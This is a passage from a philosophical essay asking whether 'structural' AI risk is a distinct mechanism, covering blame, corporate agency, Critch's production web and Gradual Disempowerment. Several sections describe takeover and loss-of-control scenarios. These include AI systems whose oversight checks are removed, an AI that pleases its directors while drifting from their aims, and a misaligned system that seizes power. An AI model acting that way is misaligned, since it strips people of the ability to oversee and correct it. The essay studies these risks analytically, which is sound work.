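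Whether a developer is to blame for the harm itself, or only for being careless, may depend on whether the other developers were careless too. *Being implicated*, a 2021 paper on guilt and indignation, describes a large group of people who pour paint solvent into a lake because a normally reliable source has told them it is harmless. Adam does the same, knowing that it is toxic. The others' solvent alone is many times the amount needed to kill the fish. The paper suggests that we can fairly resent Adam's recklessness but not blame him for the dead fish. If everyone in the group had known about the toxin, we could blame him for the dead fish too, because the fish would have died as a result of a failing that the whole group shared.

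On this view, a careless developer among innocent ones is guilty of carelessness, but developers who all knowingly cut their testing are each to blame for the disaster that follows. A race would then give more people a share of the blame, which is the opposite of what the excuse from alternative cause implies.

### Is "structural" an excuse?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger (2023) argues that most of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is structural, like climate change. He expects developers to release systems recklessly or negligently, without considering the harm to other people, unless regulation stops them. He rejects the word "misuse" for this because hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, and "accident" because it makes a foreseeable harm sound unpredictable, which absolves people who "should have known better".

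Rohin Shah, who later led the writing of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, interpreted the words the opposite way. He pointed out in a comment that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. "Structural" sounded to him much more like a claim that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that without the word "structural", people would conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that discourage care.

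The legal grades of fault that a reader listed under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* help sort out this dispute. Krueger's post includes a similar slide. The exact tests vary between legal systems, but the example of the prescription agent shows roughly how the grades differ.

| Grade of fault | What it means | The company's release |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | It wants the harm | It releases the agent in order to make patients ill |
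| Oblique intent | It doesn't want the harm but knows that it will follow | It knows the agent will confuse patients, and releases it for the revenue |
| Recklessness | It knows there is a risk and takes it without good reason | Tests suggest that the agent may confuse patients, and it goes ahead anyway |
| Negligence | It doesn't notice the risk but should have | It never tests patients with similar names, as any competent tester would |
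| Accident | Nobody could have expected it to foresee the harm | The fault needs a combination of events that no tester would have imagined |

Krueger reserves "accident" for the bottom row. Shah's example fits a broader use that includes recklessness and negligence. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, defended this use with the example of a driver who closes his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and "accidentally" drives through the front door of an IKEA. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "accident", since both sides accept that people can be to blame for harm they didn't intend.

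"Structural" describes the pressure on the company, while the grades depend on what the company knew and wanted, so the word doesn't belong in the table. A company under intense competitive pressure could be in any row. Shah's worry about how people would understand the word was still reasonable, and his own team's plan later described structural risks as harm where no single agent is at fault.

Pressure can affect whether the company was reckless, because that depends on whether it had a good reason to take the risk. The company might argue that hospitals would otherwise have bought an even more dangerous agent from its rival. If so, the early release may have prevented more illness than it caused. But the rival can make the same argument, and they can't both be right. The company would need evidence about the rival's agent, not just a belief that its own people are more responsible.

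Known pressure can also make harm easier to foresee. Thompson argues that oil company executives can be responsible if they should have known that strong incentives to finish quickly make safety lapses likely, even if they didn't predict which procedure a drilling crew would skip. Similarly, after so many employees of AI developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, the chief executives of those companies can hardly claim they had no idea that a race might lead to carelessness.

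Krueger's argument works less well for harms that come from acceptable choices. A firm that hires no trainees this year may know that graduates will find it harder to start their careers. But it has no duty to employ them, so knowing this doesn't make it guilty of anything. We can apply the grades of fault only after we have decided what people owe each other.

### Holding the company responsible

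List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right. To be an agent, a group needs something like beliefs about the world, goals, and the ability to act on both. To be responsible, it must also be able to make moral judgments and act on them, have reasonable access to the relevant information, and control its own choices. A company can meet these conditions, but the pedestrians in the stampede can't meet them as a group.

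List uses Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operating company had very poor safety standards and was sloppy at every level. But no court held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster, partly because the law focused on individual guilt. If the company is an agent, it can bear the responsibility that its individual members don't. The same would be true of the company that released the prescription agent after its directors' vote.

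The philosopher Anthony Quinton objected that talk of a group's beliefs is a metaphor. Saying that the working class is determined to resist a law, for example, only means that most workers are. List agrees that the working class is too loose a group to be an agent, but thinks companies are different. The directors' vote supports him. None of the directors wanted the release, so "the company decided to release" can't be shorthand for what most of them wanted.

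List admits that our wish for somebody to blame doesn't prove that a group is responsible. Sometimes there may be less responsibility than we would like. His theory also does little to assign responsibility for a race as a whole. The company and its rival are each agents, but they have no shared goals or joint way of making decisions, so nobody can hold "the AI race" responsible. Thompson points out that when we punish an organisation, its individual members still bear the consequences.

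### Sharing responsibility for the future

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about harms that arise when most people behave acceptably. Her book *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011, describes Sandy, a single mother who faces homelessness because she can't find an affordable flat within reach of her job. The landlords and letting agents she meets mostly treat her decently and obey the law. Young calls this *structural injustice*, because ordinary choices by many people have combined to leave Sandy, and others in her position, with very poor options.

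Young thinks that everyone who takes part in such a process shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility concerns what people do from now on and doesn't imply guilt. They can fulfil it only by acting together. How much each person should do depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change, and their ability to organise. People who break the law or deliberately harm someone are still to blame in the usual way.

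On Young's account, people whom a court would ignore share responsibility in the prescription case. Hospitals reward haste if they buy whichever agent comes out first, investors reward it by backing the leader, and engineers go along with it by working on the rushed release. No hospital would change the market by itself, but a large group could refuse to buy any agent that had not passed an independent test. Her account fits the loss of entry-level jobs even better, because each employer's decision may be acceptable.

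The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects in her foreword to the book that Young lets people off too easily. If I had a responsibility to act last year and did nothing, I have failed to meet it, so it is odd to say I deserve no blame. Young's answer is that we may criticise people who do too little, but that blame tends to make them defensive and divides those who need to cooperate. This is a sensible reason to be careful with blame at the start of a campaign, but it is less convincing once people have agreed who will do what. A hospital that signs the agreement and then secretly buys an untested agent deserves blame for breaking its promise.

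### Who can change the rules?

When so many people share responsibility, each may wait for the others to act. In later work, Thompson assigns the main duty to those with the knowledge and power to change how an organisation works. If they can see that its structure is likely to cause harm but don't change it, they may be responsible even for a very large disaster. In the prescription case, they would include anyone who could have changed the directors' voting rule or given the safety team the power to delay a release.

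One objection is that responsibility for an organisation's design is also spread across many people. They may have made their decisions over decades, and some will have retired or died. Those who noticed a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known about it. Thompson accepts this and proposes appointing particular people now to watch for defects and to make or recommend changes. If they neglect the job, we will know whom to blame next time. They must be independent enough to resist pressure and must know the organisation well, but these requirements can conflict because overseers often learn the most from friends on the inside.

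Thompson doesn't want a search for structural defects to replace a search for individual mistakes. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 said its aim was not "to assign individual blame". One of its chairs later said a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson understands the political reasons, but thinks a report that ignores individual responsibility gives future decision-makers poor guidance. An inquiry into the prescription agent should find out both who skipped which checks and why the company was in such a hurry.

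The company can improve its own procedures, but it can't remove the pressure its rival creates. A government could reduce that pressure by requiring every developer of medical agents to pass the same tests before release. If officials have that authority, know that companies are cutting their testing to keep up with one another, and do nothing, they share responsibility for the patients who fall ill. In a race between the United States and China, nobody has authority over both sides, so the duty falls on the two governments, which would have to negotiate the rules before anyone could enforce them.

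## Is structural risk a distinct mechanism?

People who divide the dangers of AI into misuse, accidents and structural risks imply that structural risk is a separate way for AI to cause harm. To deserve that status, it would have to meet three conditions:

- We can describe how the harm comes about without mentioning a malicious user or a faulty system.
- It leads us to expect something different. Arresting the offender should stop a harm from misuse, and repairing the system should stop an accident, but neither should do much about a structural harm.
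- The harm would still happen if other competent, well-meaning people took over the same positions.

The single-agent test concerns what would happen if one actor behaved differently, while the replacement condition concerns whether someone else in that position would behave differently, which depends less on the number of rivals. In the game between two AI developers, a developer that slowed down alone nearly halved the risk of disaster. But if both companies appointed new chief executives who faced the same payoffs, the new executives would race too.

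### Positions and the people who fill them

Philosophers studied this kind of explanation long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Alan Garfinkel imagines a teacher who decides in advance to give exactly one A. Mary writes the best paper and gets the A. The quality of her paper explains why she got the A and her classmates didn't, but not why there was only one. If Mary had been ill, another student would have got the A, and if the whole class had written brilliantly, all but one would still have missed out.

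Garfinkel argues that an explanation answers one question but not closely related ones. For example, why one company released an unsafe model when its rival didn't is a question about that company, but why any company released one may be a question about the competition between them.

In *Program Explanation* (1990), Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argue that a general condition can explain an event even when something more specific caused it. They describe a sealed glass flask that cracks when the water inside it boils. A particular molecule struck the glass and broke it, but the temperature of the water made it almost certain that some molecule would. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs" for the crack, much as a computer program ensures a result that the circuits produce.

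This helps the case for structural risk less than it may seem. The temperature doesn't strike a separate blow before the molecule does. Similarly, competitive pressure harms nobody until an executive cuts the testing or an engineer switches off a brake. So a structural explanation and an explanation by accident can both be true of the same crash, and the structural one need not add a step to the sequence of events.

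An example in Sally Haslanger's *What is a (social) structural explanation?* (2016) is closer to the cases that worry people about AI. Lisa and Larry are equally talented and have a new baby, but can't find affordable childcare. Women in their society earn less than men, so the family loses less income if Lisa quits her job, and she does. Haslanger accepts that Lisa made a choice, but explains it by her place in a larger arrangement that limited her options. Another sensible couple in the same place would probably have chosen the same. If employers then pay women less because they expect them to quit, choices like Lisa's also help sustain the arrangement.

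In these examples the philosopher stipulates the structure, as Garfinkel does when he says there is only one A. With a real event, somebody has to show that the replacements would have acted the same way, which can be very hard. General Dobrorolsky's remark about other men running the Russian army in 1914 implies that the most famous example of a structural cause fails the replacement condition.

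### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), is one of the most explicit attempts to describe a danger that doesn't depend on who is involved. It starts with the example of a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is *robust* because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is *agent-agnostic* because the people at the front and the back can swap places without changing where the group ends up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to do so.

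Critch's main example of a dangerous process is the *production web*. Companies buy software that can do most of a manager's job, and companies that don't buy it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until together they can operate without anyone outside the web. They give their former workers generous payoffs and sell their products very cheaply, so nobody can make a legal case that the companies are doing harm. Regulators can't keep up with the transactions. By the time people are sure that the companies no longer serve them, they are too dependent on the companies to stop them. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

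Critch then retells the story with different actors. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate to keep up instead of losing business to digital currencies, and countries with strict rules have to relax them or lose influence. In a faster version, software-run organisations take over much of the economy in about a year. Each version ends the same way because the actors face the same pressure to produce more.

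Critch calls that pressure a *control loop*, meaning a process that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat does. A company that slows down loses customers to one that hasn't, so production continues to speed up. Such a loop would give structural risk a causal step of its own. Critch thinks Zwetsloot and Dafoe have a similar idea but pay little attention to these loops. The avalanche comparison, for example, has no such loop, because the snow doesn't rebuild the slope after a skier turns back. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* equates the avalanche idea with Critch's, and so leaves out the loop's robustness.

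However, retelling a story with the same ending doesn't show that the process is robust. Critch changed which actors took each step, but never let a regulator or a tax interrupt the loop. A harder test would give someone a real chance to stop the loop.

In Critch's account, these processes can also include accidents. In another story, two countries threaten each other with annihilation, and one country's attack detector malfunctions. War follows whether a computer or a misinformed officer gives the order to retaliate. A more reliable detector would reduce the danger, as would less distrust between the countries, and Critch recommends both kinds of remedy.

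Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under the post that the production web depends on ordinary misalignment. He asked why an AI that really served its company's shareholders would let them run out of food and air. Critch answered that the directors themselves would tell the AI to stop checking its decisions with them, because the checks slowed the company down. Each board would wish the others would stop removing these checks. Christiano considered it a textbook case of misalignment when an AI keeps its directors happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want.

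Both of them could be right about the causes. The boards would keep checking without the pressure, and their checks would matter less if the AI were better. But if Christiano is right that fixing the AI would be enough to stop the harm, the production web fails the second condition.

They also disagree about how strong the pressure would be. Christiano considers owners who reinvest 95% of their income when the average is 99%. If wealth grows in proportion to what people reinvest, their wealth grows about 6,900-fold (10,000 to the power 95/99) while the economy grows 10,000-fold. Their share falls by just under a third, though Christiano estimated about half. Either way, an owner could spend generously on human welfare and stay rich for a very long time. Critch replies that small advantages are dangerous because they don't alarm regulators and still add up.

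Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that governments would let it get that far. He thought a few powerful states could restrain the companies, and that the leaders of those states would not want to die. If AI advisers were honest enough to warn these leaders, he thought, the problem would be more like avoiding nuclear war than slowing climate change.

### Losing power without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed successor to the production web and relies less on a single kind of pressure. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any sudden jump in what AI can do. David Krueger, who had argued that most existential risk from AI is structural, co-wrote it.

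People influence large institutions partly through direct controls, such as voting and buying choices. In the conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions also tend to serve people because they depend on human participation. A company needs workers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to write its songs. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after the people who used to fill them.

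The losses could reinforce one another. Suppose a government collects most of its taxes from a few automated companies. It has more to fear from an unhappy company than from unemployed voters, so it writes rules that suit the companies. Those rules make it cheaper to replace the remaining workers, and the government then depends on the companies even more.

The harm here comes mainly from people losing their bargaining power, unlike in a race for a prize. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, none of which causes a single decisive event. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, defended the argument in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. According to the interview summary, people would lose control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told".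 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, regards this as the default outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first.

If they are right, gradual disempowerment meets all the conditions. But Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doesn't consider it an important risk in its own right. He sees it as a useful way to think about two other risks, misaligned AI and the concentration of power among a few people.

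Davidson points out that people would still own capital after their wages disappeared. If AI systems earn nothing, all the income goes to human owners. That could make a few people enormously powerful and leave everybody else with very little, but it would not disempower humanity as a whole. The leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and these leaders would be few enough to make a deal. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

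Kulveit replied that formal power can outlast real power. Britain still collects its taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend them. Another participant answered that people noticed when English kings lost that power, since one king was beheaded and another was deposed. The example supports Kulveit's claim that a title can remain after its power is gone, but it is poor evidence that this can happen quietly.

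Defenders of the paper also argued that capital is a less secure source of power than it looks. Workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but people who live only on investments depend entirely on the state to protect their property. If the state no longer needs them, their property is safe only as long as the state chooses to protect it.

Much of the dispute is about whether keeping people in charge sets a group back once or keeps slowing its growth. If one of two equally large rival groups gives up 10% of its resources once to keep its humans in control, then grows as fast as the other, it keeps 47% of their combined resources for good. If instead it gives up nothing at the start but grows by only 90% a year while its rival doubles, it has 37% after ten years and about 7% after fifty. Critics of the paper mostly expect a single setback, because a well-aligned AI could pursue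 growth just as hard for owners who remain in charge. The paper's defenders expect people to keep finding that they can get ahead by checking a little less.

Davidson also built the strongest version of the argument he could, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this version, AI systems don't seek power but aren't fully truthful or loyal either, and hundreds of firms compete to sell them. Customers who profit from handing over decisions adopt beliefs that justify it, and stop wanting to hear about the dangers. He thinks this threat is distinct. He also accepts that market forces could concentrate power by a very different route from a coup, even if a small elite remained in control. Arresting conspirators, which would prevent a coup, wouldn't help here because there would be none.

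The AI's flaws still matter in that version. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay argued that *corrigibility*, which roughly means that an AI lets people correct it, would solve gradual disempowerment. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors conceded that the relationship between gradual disempowerment and AI takeover "isn't very fleshed-out in the paper". That author was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it could make a takeover more likely. To that extent, gradual disempowerment helps cause a kind of accident and isn't an alternative to one.

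In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that the argument treats society as too passive. Jedlička says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. People who lose their jobs and influence can strike, vote or riot, and governments can change course. Jedlička borrows the image of technology as an open door that people may decline to walk through.

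This is a serious objection to any prediction of smooth decline. Such predictions leave out resistance, like that of the AI developers' employees who asked for a way to slow down in 2026. But resistance may fail, or may come after people have lost the means to resist effectively. Jedlička's example of a bank run also shows how sensible reactions can do harm. Depositors who believe a bank will fail have good reason to withdraw their money, and by doing so they make it fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society in a similar way before the technology arrives. That would be a structural harm if structure includes what people believe.

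### A new name for old problems?

Incentives contribute to most misuse and most accidents. A ransomware gang attacks for money, and an engineer skips a test to go home earlier. If an incentive is enough to make a harm structural, the category covers nearly every harm.

A mechanism can still be distinct when it overlaps with others. Smoking and asbestos cause lung cancer in different ways, and many patients have been exposed to both. But the overlap means we can't assign every harm to exactly one category.

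Sam Clarke, who wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* with Jess Whittlestone, later called the idea a confusing abstraction. Clarke was replying to a reader who had complained that the Uber crash was not simply an accident, because the engineers must have known they were making the car less safe. We could classify each harm by whether malice, incompetence or incentives mostly caused it, but Clarke found it unclear what "mostly" would mean.

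A simple case supports Clarke. Suppose a crash happens only if a manager rushes the work and an engineer skips a check. Removing either cause would have prevented the whole crash, so each accounts for 100% of it. Gan's model of racing labs had the same problem, because competition's share of the avoidable risk depended on the order of the calculation. We can still ask which change would reduce the risk most cheaply without labeling the harm.

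Structural risk may also be a new name for problems that social scientists already understood. Jervis's security dilemma covers much of the nuclear example. The danger that test cars pose to pedestrians is an externality, and a race to cut testing is a collective action problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves describe structural risks as "collective risks", which leaders can reduce for their mutual benefit. Gradual disempowerment has a precedent in research on *rentier states*, whose governments get their money from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens' taxes.

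The older terms have the advantage of suggesting a remedy. If the problem is an externality, a government can make companies pay for the damage. If it is a collective action problem, the companies need an enforceable agreement. "Structural" suggests only that incentives should change, but not which ones. The newer term does draw attention to the moment when a technology moves people from a harmless situation into a harmful one, as a larger reward for speed did in the two-developer game. That is useful to look for, but economists would recognise it as the ordinary study of how behaviour changes when payoffs do.

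The mechanism isn't unique to AI either. Kilian accepts that all general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the personal computer, have indirect effects that spread through society. A study of structural risk from AI therefore has to explain what AI changes that earlier inventions didn't. *Gradual Disempowerment* has the clearest answer, because its argument requires a technology that can replace people in almost every role at once. Electric motors replaced much physical labor, but factories still needed workers.

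The most damaging objection is that a loose version of the idea can explain any result, so no result is evidence for it. Someone using it can say that competition made a company rush out an unsafe model or, if the company cancels the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, that customers and staff gave it an incentive to be careful.

A stricter version of the claim can be tested and proved wrong. Calvano and colleagues weakened the threat of retaliation between pricing programs, and if the programs had stayed as profitable, the researchers would have needed another explanation. Nobody has yet tested the production web or gradual disempowerment in a way that could prove either wrong.

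### Three verdicts

There are broadly three ways to answer the question, and they lead us to expect different things when we investigate a harm.

| Verdict on structural risk | What we should find behind an observed harm | What would count against the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A separate mechanism | The same sequence of causes as in other structural harms, which new people in the same positions would repeat | Structural harms that come about in unrelated ways and need unrelated remedies |
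| A family of mechanisms | One of several known sequences, with a remedy that may not work for the others | One remedy that works for all of them, or harms that match no known sequence |
| A perspective on any risk | Incentives that contributed something, along with any malice or mistakes | No single harm, only a long record of inquiries in which studying incentives never helped |

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, come close to the perspective view. They describe two routes to catastrophe from AI that surpasses humans at virtually all mental work. A misaligned system could seize power, or people could misuse an aligned one. They treat social factors as making either route more or less likely, rather than as a third route.

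If structural risk is a mechanism or a family of mechanisms, a new owner of one of the German petrol stations who kept the same pricing software should earn much the same high margins, and a rule that slowed rivals' reactions should reduce those margins. Neither prediction follows from the view that structural risk is a perspective, which only gives an investigator reason to look at the owners' incentives as well as the software sellers' intentions.

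Comparing the petrol stations with other cases counts against the idea of one separate mechanism. Slower price reactions would not help graduates whom no firm wants to train because a rival could hire them away. Neither slower price reactions nor a way to stop such hiring would help a president who fears for the country's submarines. In the AI teams that built unsafe hospital software, nobody was competing, and putting one agent in charge of safety helped. In all these cases, people or programs responded to the positions they were in, but the steps from position to harm were different.

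This evidence best fits the view that structural risk is a family of mechanisms rather than a single one. Some of these mechanisms have more support than others. Researchers have tested retaliation between pricing programs by experiment, while the loss of human bargaining power remains an argument about the future. People who hold this view can still use the structural perspective to decide where to look for causes, without assuming what they will find. An investigator who looked for structural causes of the Uber crash and expected a race would have found better evidence of weak regulation than of a race.
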